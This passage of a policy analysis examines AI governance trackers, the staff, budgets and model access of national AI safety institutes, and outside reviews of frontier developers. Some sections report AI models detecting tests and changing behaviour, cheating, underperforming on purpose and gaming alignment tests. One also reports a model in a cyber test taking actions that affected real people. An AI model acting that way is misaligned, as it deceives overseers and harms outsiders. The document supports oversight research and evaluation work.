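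In April 2026 a federal court stayed enforcement of Colorado's 2024 AI act, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department had joined a lawsuit against it. On 14 May, Governor Polis signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the 2024 act will never apply, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). The new law drops the general duty of care and the annual impact assessments. It keeps duties on transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, and the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

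The AI Index counts laws passed, not laws in force, so repealing the 2024 act leaves Colorado's total at 11. The replacement might add a twelfth. Its title refers to "automated decision-making technology", according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, so it will count only if its text contains the words "artificial intelligence". A bill that only delayed the act would also count if it contained that phrase. Colorado has passed two broad AI laws in two and a half years, and as of early December 2026 no company has yet had to comply with either.

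### Strategies, policy databases and readiness scores

A national AI strategy is further from oversight than a law, because a government can publish one without creating any duty or power. The AI Index maps these strategies using data from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. Stanford HAI warns that the data cover what governments have published, not how well they carried it out, so readers should treat the results as "policy intent rather than actual progress".

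France shows how far intent and progress can differ, even in a rich country with a long-standing AI strategy. The national audit court, the Cour des comptes (2025), examined the strategy's second phase, covering 2023 to 2025. The state budgeted €1.1 billion, a third less than it had announced, and had used 35% of that by 30 June 2025. With six months to go, it had therefore used about 23% of the amount announced. Most of the budget was for research, training and getting companies to adopt AI, so even full spending would have shown little about oversight.

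Oxford Insights also publishes a Government AI Readiness Index. The 2025 edition has 69 indicators under six headings: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. A government can raise its score by using AI in public services or helping companies develop it, even if it has never tested a frontier model. The overall score is therefore a poor proxy for oversight capacity, though these are reasonable things to include in an index of readiness.

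The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a continuously updated database of national AI policies, which is more useful for finding policies than for judging them. It lists strategies, funding programmes and advisory bodies as well as regulations, and governments themselves supply much of the information.

Counts of equipment need the same care. The AI Index reports that in 2025 there were 85 public or partly public AI supercomputers in China, 44 in Europe and Central Asia, and 41 in North America. Each machine counts as one, regardless of its size. Stanford HAI, which publishes the index, describes the count as a proxy for national computing capacity, not a full measure of it.

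### The map of safety institutes

Stanford HAI also maps the world's AI safety institutes in its chapter on responsible AI. The data and the three categories (operational, announced, network member only) come from a 2025 article by Kore and Dhawan for the organisation All Tech Is Human, which they presented as a snapshot of a longer report to come. They define an established institute as one that already functions, "with defined leadership, funding, and operational frameworks", so an institute can qualify without having tested any models.

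The AI Index used the snapshot about a year later, when parts of it were out of date. It calls the US institute "USAISI", the name that the Trump administration dropped in 2025. It also lists Germany's institute as in development, although the German government decided to create one only two months after the AI Index came out. Officials may already have been planning it, but the listing shows how loosely a tracker can use the word "announced".

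The AI Index wrongly names Current AI as France's safety institute. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) describes a $400 million partnership to widen access to datasets, pay for open-source tools and develop ways to measure AI's social and environmental effects. Its funders include the French government, Salesforce, several foundations and Google, which also develops frontier models. The partnership is interested in auditing, but it isn't a state body that tests advanced models.

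France's actual institute is INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security. It brings together four existing public bodies: the cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory LNE and a centre of expertise on digital regulation. According to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), the government created no new legal structure for INESIA, which is the French member of the international network. INESIA launched on 31 January 2025, and its three tasks are evaluating models, securing advanced models and supporting regulation (LNE, 2025). Current AI launched less than two weeks later at the Paris summit, which may explain why the two are confused.

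The mistake is hard to notice because it doesn't change the total: France counts as one country with an institute whichever name is listed. Anyone who tried to find out how many models the French institute had tested would quickly discover that they had the wrong organisation, but mapping which countries have institutes doesn't require that check.

INESIA also shows that a count can miss capacity that already exists. When INESIA launched, LNE had worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and carried out over 1,500 evaluations, though of many kinds of AI, including image processing and robotics. A count would have gone from zero to one on 31 January 2025, while the same people probably kept doing much the same work. INESIA's contribution, at least at first, was coordination and a seat in the network.

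Official sources also disagree on the number of institutes. LNE described France as joining a network of ten institutes and named Kenya as one of the countries, whereas Kore and Dhawan list Kenya as a network member without an institute. LNE also named Canada and South Korea, whose institutes the AI Index still listed as in development more than a year later. None of these lists gives the staff or budget of each institute. The Stanford HAI chapter that reports the spread of institutes also reports that AI companies' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 in 2025.

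### Looking for implementation

The Global Index on Responsible AI, from the South African think tank Global Center on AI Governance, comes closer to measuring what governments do. Its second edition, published in 2026, covers 135 countries. The think tank explains the method and main results in *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*.

The researchers turned international commitments, such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the OECD's AI principles, into indicators. They hired one local expert in each country to collect evidence, which produced more than 68,000 data points covering November 2023 to September 2025. The indicators fall under three pillars: AI policy, civil society engagement, and enabling conditions in the country. They cover five subjects: government use of AI in public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion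 and diversity, labour and skills, and trust and safety.

Within the policy pillar, the experts checked whether a country had a framework on the subject, meaning a law, policy, strategy or set of guidelines. They also looked for any sign that the government was carrying it out, such as an institution, a budget, a monitoring system or a consultation. A plain count of policies includes only the frameworks.

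Countries scored 35 out of 100 on average. The experts found evidence of implementation for 55% of active frameworks, and for 45% of those in the Global South. The rate also varied by subject. In Africa, it was about 66% for policies on labour and skills but only 20% for those on ethics and sustainability. Of the 55 countries with a framework on children's rights and AI, 27 showed any evidence of implementing it.

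Many of the frameworks are also not legally binding. In the Global South, the average number of topics that a country's frameworks cover rose from 2.5 to 4.7 between the two editions, but 78% of the framework cases there are non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North. About 45% of the Global South cases show evidence of implementation. If the 78% and 45% figures describe the same set of cases, at most 22% of cases are both binding and implemented, and the true share could be much lower.

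A government can pass the "evidence of implementation" test with a budget or a consultation, even if no company or agency changes its behaviour. Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress* (2026) reports that the study measures whether policies work, but the method supports only the weaker claim that governments have done something to carry them out. The test can also miss real work, because an expert may find no evidence either when a government does little or when it publishes little about what it does.

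Changes between editions are also hard to interpret. The United States ranked fifth in the first edition, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *AI Governance Fails to Deliver* (2024), and is now outside the top fifteen. Federal deregulation may explain some of the drop, but the second edition also puts more weight on the difference between having a policy and implementing it. Other trackers are hard to compare across editions for the same reason. Stanford HAI changed its method for counting laws after the 2025 AI Index and warns that the numbers may not match. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, which rates countries on 12 metrics, has also revised its metrics.

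If trackers measured the same thing, they would rank countries in roughly the same order. The table compares the AI Index's law count with the Global Index's score for the nine G20 countries whose exact scores the Global Center lists in its summary.

| Country | AI-related laws passed, 2016–2025 | Global Index score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25 | 53.3 |
| South Korea | 17 | 47.7 |
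| France | 10 | 70.3 |
| Japan | 10 | 55.7 |
| Italy | 9 | 72.7 |
| Brazil | 3 | 63.3 |
| Australia | 2 | 56.4 |
| Canada | 1 | 55.2 |
| China | 1 | 43.6 |

The correlation between the two columns is about −0.05, so the law count was practically no help in predicting a country's score in this sample. Nine countries are too few to prove much, and the summary gives scores only for the leading countries in each region.

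Neither column is a good guide to who could oversee a frontier developer. The Global Index focuses on human rights and counts policies on gender, language and workers' rights as well as safety. Kyrgyzstan scores 51.6, ahead of South Korea and Singapore and just behind the United States. Few people would expect Kyrgyzstan to be better placed than South Korea to examine a frontier model, though the ranking may be a fair judgement of rights-based AI policy.

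Averages across countries have another problem, because AI development is concentrated in a few of them. The United States and China account for about two-thirds of all releases in the AI Index's figures on published AI models, which include many small models. For frontier AI, what those two governments can find out and change matters far more than what most others can. If 100 of the 135 countries in the Global Index each gained five points and the rest stayed the same, the world average would rise by 3.7 points, even if the United States and China were among those that had not improved. Counts of signatures have the same problem. At the Paris summit in February 2025, 60 countries endorsed a declaration on inclusive AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

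## How much staff and money do the government institutes have?

Lists of AI safety institutes rarely give each one's staff or budget, so readers have to look for those figures in national accounts and budget documents. These are detailed for the United States and reasonably good for the United Kingdom, but official figures for most other countries are hard to find.

Budget figures also come in several kinds, which press reports often mix. A government may announce a sum that covers several years, a legislature then approves money for each year, and the agency may spend a different amount. NIST, the standards agency that houses the US institute, committed only $38.2 million of the $51.0 million that Congress approved for all of its AI work in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. Some of the rest probably moved into 2026, when NIST planned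 to commit $70.0 million although Congress had approved $56.0 million. Staff numbers also depend on what is counted. NIST's AI work had 93 posts in 2026, but the agency expected only 82 full-time workers' worth of labour.

### Britain's institute after three years

The UK institute is the clearest case of an announced body that became a capable one. In April 2023 it was a newly announced taskforce. According to the UK science department's accounts for the year to March 2026 (DSIT, 2026), the institute had more than 100 technical staff, had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers. It had also published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, on what advanced models can do in areas such as cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

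DSIT calls the UK institute the leading government body in the world for AI safety and security research. The department has an obvious reason to praise its own institute, but the behaviour of outsiders supports the claim. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including in the United States, use Inspect, the institute's free software for testing models, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). They would have no need to adopt it if it didn't work. Developers, who have little reason to invent flaws in their own products, also credit the institute with finding some. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's published document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre.

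Inspect also makes national budgets a slightly misleading guide to capacity. An institute with three engineers can run tests that British engineers built, so part of the UK's spending increases other countries' capacity.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the AI Security Institute with bringing top technical people into government at lower salaries than the private sector offers. They cite support for urgent and specialist recruitment from the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring. The institute attributes its appeal partly to its computing resources, early access to leading models, and a structure that lets it "operate like a startup" inside government. Its staff include senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. DSIT has also created a team to find AI specialists for the whole department, and an exchange programme for outside experts.

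One of the institute's recent results depended on keeping such a team together. The institute estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, match the cyber skills of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. To find a trend like this, testers have to run comparable tests on both kinds of model for more than a year, which would be difficult for an institute with high turnover or uncertain funding.

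The institute's funding is harder to determine. DSIT's planned research budget for the four years from April 2026 includes £240 million for the institute, or £60 million a year if spread evenly. The department's table of its main areas of spending for the year that had just ended has no separate line for the institute, so readers can't use it to compare planned and actual spending. That comparison would be useful because the department's AI group underspent its capital budget by £21.3 million that year, owing to a supercomputer project. The institute describes its funding and computing resources as "substantial" but gives no figures.

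The institute has weaknesses that more money would not fix. It has no legal power to make companies share models, and in September 2026 it lost early access for 17 days after the White House intervened. It has also had an interim director, a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ appointed by the government in September 2025, though interim leadership is not a reliable sign that an institute is failing.

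### One American centre, three names

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, the name in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). (OpenAI's version of the name has "Standards" before "Innovation".)

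The centre's work has changed along with its name. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed its focus areas as spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting US AI from adversaries. Some of this work involves testing models, but some is trade promotion. Part of the centre's small budget therefore pays for work that has little to do with overseeing American developers.

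The US centre had two directors in four months. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer reports that people attributed the move partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In early November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in. In developing countries, the turnover of central bank governors was a better guide to the banks' independence than the law, and the US centre did badly by that measure in 2026.

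The centre also became less transparent. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website on the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The halt may not have been total at first, since veda.ng, a commentator's website, lists a US evaluation of a Chinese model and a joint note with the UK institute, both from July.

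In its budget request to Congress, NIST proposed measuring the centre's performance by the number of reports it publishes on frontier models: four in 2027 with existing funding, or eight with the extra money the president wanted. This measure is crude, but unlike a count of institutes, it would show if the centre stopped publishing.

Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still evaluating models and doing research much as it had since its founding. Many people think it has some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. The centre can probably judge a model about as well as before, but Congress, researchers and the public learn much less about what it finds.

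In October, Reuters relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help run the centre six months earlier. On 8 November, the Associated Press cited two anonymous former officials as saying that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

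Critics of the arrangement worry that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to suit the AI industry. As long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders will struggle to find out whether this has happened.

Supporters of the move reasonably think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. When the government restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, the centre had apparently tested the technology only days before, yet Transformer found that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. Officials with better access to the president had more influence. Testing does little for oversight if nobody in power reads the results, and a place in the White House might lead officials to read them.

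Kratsios told a House committee in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The president's budget request for 2027 would cut NIST's funding by 28%, excluding one-off projects that Congress had added. The only programme increase in the request was for the centre.

The UK institute's experience suggests that an institute can be close to the head of government and still publish. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute sits inside a government department, yet it publishes regularly. If the US centre resumes publishing from its new position, the supporters' case will look much stronger. A bill before Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish the centre in law, making it harder for a president to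 reshape or close.

### Why estimates of the US budget differ

Published figures for the centre's annual budget range from $10 million to about $100 million. Most are correct, but they measure different things.

| Annual figure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | Money that Congress set aside for the centre | Approved, as a ceiling |
| $11m | Starting point for NIST's 2027 request | Planning figure |
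| $15m | The $10m plus half of a two-year loan | Estimate for 2026 |
| $20m | Funding in the AI Security and Innovation Act | Proposed |
| $27m or $28m | The president's request for 2027 | Requested |
| $84m | Cost of doing everything in the administration's AI plan | Estimate of need |
| About $100m | What the bill's sponsor thinks the centre needs | Opinion |

The $10 million is a maximum. Congress's instructions for the 2026 budget set aside "up to" that amount, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill*. FedScoop reports that the centre received the same sum in each of the two previous years, so its regular funding did not grow while the models it tests became far more capable.

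The $15 million figure includes money from another source. In July 2024 the government's Technology Modernization Fund put $10 million towards expanding what was then the AI Safety Institute, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, describes this as a loan spread over the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, and counts half of it, $5 million, towards 2026. Fiscal year 2026 ended on 30 September 2026. Unless the government extended the loan, $10 million is the better figure for the new fiscal year, and the Associated Press used it in November.

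The loan also explains most of the difference between two comparisons with Britain. The Associated Press put the US centre's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer wrote that the UK institute had almost six times the funding. At $1.33 to the pound, the UK's planned £60 million a year is about $80 million, which is eight times $10 million but only a little over five times $15 million.

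The president's request is reported as either $27 million or $28 million, and inflation probably accounts for the difference. NIST's submission to Congress describes an increase of $16 million on a base of $11 million. It measures the increase from a base that already includes $0.9 million for inflation, and arrives at a total AI budget of $73.0 million for NIST. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) adds an increase of $17 million to the same $11 million. That increase matches the gap between the $73.0 million total and the $56.0 million approved for 2026.

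The largest figures are estimates of need. IFP estimated the staff required for each task that the administration's AI Action Plan gives the centre, after talking to leading testing organisations, and added overheads, contractors and computing. A centre that could run basic evaluations and set baseline standards would cost $26 million a year by its estimate, and one that could do everything in the plan would cost $84 million. The larger total includes about $10 million for work such as shaping international standards and coordinating with industry, so not all of it would pay for oversight. IFP is also campaigning for more funding, but the president's request roughly matches its lower estimate, which suggests that the administration and its critics disagree more about how much the centre should do than about what the work would cost.

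Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors the AI Security and Innovation Act, said at the hearing where Kratsios spoke that the centre would eventually need close to $100 million a year. He had offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because he thought nobody could yet know the exact figure.

### Hiring against the developers

Kratsios told the committee that government struggles to recruit the specialists who test models, because they could easily earn more at a company. NIST's request lists 34 new posts at the centre, with an average salary of about $145,500. The five evaluation scientists and two offensive cybersecurity specialists among them would each earn $143,913 or $169,279, depending on grade.

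IFP assumed the centre would need to pay technical staff about $195,200 on average, which is 36% more than the lower of those salaries and 15% more than the higher. It also argued that the centre would need to pay senior researchers more than the normal federal maximum, which NIST can do under special hiring rules. So the request would probably leave the centre short of senior people, unless enough are willing to take a large pay cut.

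Salaries are also a small part of the increase. They would take $3.7 million of the $16 million in the first year, because NIST assumed that the new posts would be vacant a quarter of the time. Research contracts, other services and equipment would take much of the rest. An agency can sign a contract faster than it can hire a scientist, so its spending may rise well before its ability to judge models does.

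Kratsios wants to bring in talented people for "tours of duty", short spells in government. These could work well, since somebody who has recently trained frontier models knows where to look for problems. But a tester who expects to return to industry may hesitate to embarrass a future employer. Burns's removal points to another problem, which is that an administration loses many of the few candidates with the right experience if it distrusts people because of the company they came from.

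The US centre has no public headcount comparable to the UK's, but two rough methods suggest it has about 30 technical staff. Transformer reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff as the US centre, and a third of the UK's 100 or so technical staff is about 33. IFP puts the cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so $10 million would pay for at most 29 people, with nothing left for computing. On those figures, the 34 new posts would roughly double the centre's staff.

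Developers are much larger. A company with 2,000 technical staff would have twenty times as many as the UK institute and almost seventy times as many as the US centre. Institutes need fewer staff than developers because testing a model takes far less work than building one, but they have to keep up with every leading developer at once. If five developers each released four important models a year, and each institute did nothing but test all 20, the UK institute's 100 staff could spend five person-years on each model and the US centre's staff could spend one and a half. In practice, both bodies also have many other duties.

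However, counting only the centre understates the US government's resources. Its $10 million is less than a fifth of what Congress approved for NIST's AI work in 2026, and IFP expects the Department of Energy and other agencies to help develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Some of that expertise would exist without the centre.

### Eleven bodies compared

Official figures are much scarcer for the other bodies often listed as institutes. Two commentary sites fill some of the gaps. One, veda.ng, covers most of these bodies, and the other, a blog called hey.paris, describes Australia's plans. The figures marked "unofficial" below come from these sites and are weaker evidence than a budget or a set of accounts. "Not published" means that neither the main official documents above nor the two sites give the item, though an institute may have released it elsewhere.

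| Body | Staff | Money | Computing power | Leadership or home | Testing record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Over 100 technical | £240m planned over four years; past spending not published | "Substantial", no figure | Interim director, appointed September 2025 | Over 30 models tested |
| United States | About 30 technical (estimate) | Up to $10m a year approved | Not published | Head of NIST is acting director | Publication stopped in June 2026 |
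| EU AI Office | Over 125 in all roles (unofficial) | €46.5m to set up (unofficial) | Not published | European Commission | Not published |
| Japan | About 23 (unofficial) | Not published | Not published | Government IT agency | Not published |
| Singapore | Not published | S$10m a year (unofficial) | Not published | University centre and a government agency | Not published |
| South Korea | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
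| Canada | Not published | C$50m pledged in 2024 (unofficial) | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| France | Not published | Not published | Not published | Four existing public bodies | Not published |
| India | Not published | ₹205m ceiling (unofficial) | Not published | National AI programme | Not published |
| Australia | Still hiring in late 2025 (unofficial) | A$29.9m pledged in 2025 (unofficial) | Not published | Announced by the industry minister | Not published |
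| Kenya | No institute | None | None | Member of the network only | None |

None of the figures in the money column is confirmed spending. The British figure is a plan, the American one is an approved ceiling, and the Canadian and Australian ones are pledges. The Indian figure is the most that the government's AI programme could spend on "safe and trusted AI", about 0.2% of the programme's total. Adding up the column would mix promises for several years with approvals for one.

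The computing column is nearly empty. Without computing figures, an outsider can't tell whether an institute with enough staff could run a demanding evaluation.

Institute budgets are also easy to confuse with other spending. South Korea's 2026 budget includes ₩10.1 trillion for AI, but veda.ng warns that this is industrial policy, not the institute's funding. In France, four organisations share the institute's work, so it may not have a separate budget line.

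The British staff figure covers only technical staff, while the European one covers everyone in the AI Office, which also enforces the EU's AI law and was recruiting about 40 more people for that work in the summer of 2026. The EU office could therefore be larger than the UK institute and still have fewer people able to examine a model. A lawyer who drafts an information request contributes to oversight as much as an engineer who runs a test, but in a different way.

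Subject to those cautions, the four bodies with a known or estimated staff figure have about 278 people between them. The EU AI Office and the UK institute account for 81% of these, and adding the US centre brings the share to 92%. These percentages are too high because they leave out staff at the institutes with no figures. If Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, India and Australia each had 20 people, the top two would have 57% of the total and the top three 64%. The top two make up 18% of the eleven bodies.

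Money looks even more concentrated, but the estimate is weaker because only the UK, the United States and Singapore have figures that can be annualized. These total about $98 million a year, at $1.33 to the pound and $0.77 to the Singapore dollar. The UK accounts for 82% of that, and the UK and the United States together for 92%. Including an annual budget for the EU AI Office would lower both shares, perhaps by a lot.

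Staff are so concentrated that if the UK institute lost a quarter of its technical team, the group would lose more people than Japan's whole institute is thought to employ.

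## How much can government testers see, and who decides?

Despite its staff and money, the UK institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to share it and accepts the terms of the test. "Evaluated by a safety institute" can therefore mean that specialists spent days probing a model with its safeguards removed, or that they tried much the same product that customers would get a week later.

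### What a developer can share or hold back

Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it, and an institute may get an early one. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports the UK institute's tests of two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in a simulated attack on a company network. The earlier checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6. The later one was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. With only ten attempts each, luck could explain part of the difference, but testers who saw only the earlier checkpoint would probably have underestimated the model.

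Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Testing with safeguards on shows how well the public product resists misuse, while testing with them off shows what the model could do for someone who got past them. Cybersecurity testers normally work with safeguards off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Otherwise they could mistake a model's refusal for a lack of ability.

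Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide the full text from customers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used this reasoning when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an automated review of the reasoning helped show that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and caught many cases of cheating. Someone who sees only a model's final answers would struggle to judge whether it is cheating or underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

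A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A tester with the weights could study the model's inner workings, train it further to bring out hidden abilities, and keep testing if the developer stopped cooperating. Developers have a good reason to refuse, because a leaked copy would give away their most valuable product. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, and that this problem remains even with full access to weights and training logs.

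Information about training helps testers interpret a good result. A model may behave well in a test because it is safe, or because its developer trained it on very similar tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that outsiders find it hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the standard alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended.

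The terms of access also determine what testers may publish. If a developer can block reports, the public sees only the ones that developer accepts. An institute also needs to be free to say when a company has refused its request for a model. Otherwise, outsiders may assume that the institute tested the model or chose not to.

### Seventeen days without new models

In September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK institute. The company described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and promised to work with the US government to widen access. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the Claude Opus 5.5 launch as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

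Politico reported the reason on 24 September. The White House, through the Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a senior official's explanation to Politico: "Because they're American companies". The official added that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared new models with partners. That is a reasonable aim when a model may be able to find weaknesses in government networks. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, and Henry de Zoete, who by then led the institute, acknowledged it had no access to Anthropic's model.

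On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped the request. American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) reported that the UK government was meanwhile preparing to call for international regulation of AI.

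Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute regained access after 17 days, which is exactly the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. The interruption was probably longer for Anthropic's models, because the company had already withheld Mythos 5.1 when Politico's report came out.

During the dispute, the institute kept the same team, planned budget and access agreements with developers. It could still test models it already had or that anyone could buy, but it lost almost all its ability to examine new American models before release. Yearly staff and spending figures would not show this loss.

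The institute's access before a launch can be shorter than seventeen days. Its main test of one OpenAI model in November took four days and ended less than a week before the company published its safety documentation. An interruption of two or three weeks could therefore cover the whole period in which outside testers might have influenced a release.

The White House made a request without using a law, Anthropic appears to have agreed, and the UK had no power to insist. In practice, the institute needed consent from both the developer and the developer's home government.

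### Four days with GPT-6.2 Astra

The AI Security Institute soon showed what it could test with good access. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports how three OpenAI models performed on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the institute's earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no weak route deliberately left for models to find.

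OpenAI shared GPT-6.2 Astra with the institute before releasing it, and the tests ran from 10 to 13 November. The institute switched off the cyber safeguards and gave the models no human help.

| Model | Runs in which it compromised the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

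Both Astra models did original security research, which the institute had not seen before in its simulations. The institute had expected the network to remain a challenge for much longer.

A result like this is more informative when testers have time for repeated runs. If the runs are independent, a model that succeeds 78% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times out of 12. With only three runs, a model that succeeds 37% of the time has the same chance of a perfect score, so 12 successes are much stronger evidence of a high success rate. At 15.4 hours each, 12 runs in a row would take more than seven days, so the institute must have run some at the same time to finish in four.

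The test also had limits, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out in detail. No security team watched the network or responded to the attack, so the test could not show whether an alert defender would catch the models. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold inside. The results are therefore strong evidence that the models can take over a well-defended network from within, but weaker evidence that they can break in from outside.

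Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, another outside evaluation, reached a more limited conclusion. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". The two findings may be compatible, since the evaluators used different targets and the UK simulation gave the model a head start. But someone who knows only that two outside bodies evaluated the model would miss this difference, which concerns the ability that matters most for this model.

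Good access also creates risks. In an earlier UK test of Anthropic's Mythos 5, also with safeguards off, the institute deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published a report on the incident on 4 August. It no longer allows internet access as standard, and it kept access off for Zero Energy. The August report embarrassed both the institute and Anthropic, so its publication is some evidence that the institute can release unwelcome findings.

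### METR reads Anthropic's risk report

The Zero Energy test covered one dangerous ability in depth, but it could not show how OpenAI monitors the models it uses inside the company. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic addressed that kind of question with much shallower access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August and described their work as "relatively lightweight".

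The reviewers saw the internal version of the report, which included material Anthropic had removed from the public one. Some of the removed examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The confidential version had given a few people important information that the public could not get, but they had no way to check whether that version was complete.

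Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments, none of which altered a conclusion. This is reassuring about the published review but less so about the arrangement, because readers might never have heard of a review that Anthropic had vetoed.

METR got better terms for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic shared its private report and extensive other data. The company could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold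 for AI that speeds up AI research. The two reviews covered different subjects, so better access may not explain the sharper finding.

METR's experience with several companies is better evidence that access matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how, in those two months, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read their hidden reasoning and review confidential evidence. In a June progress report, METR (2026) said this access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. It also argued for regular reviews of whole companies instead of a single test at each model's launch. Launch tests miss models that a company uses only internally. When Anthropic assessed its own risks in July, it had not released its most capable model.

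### The case for leaving access voluntary

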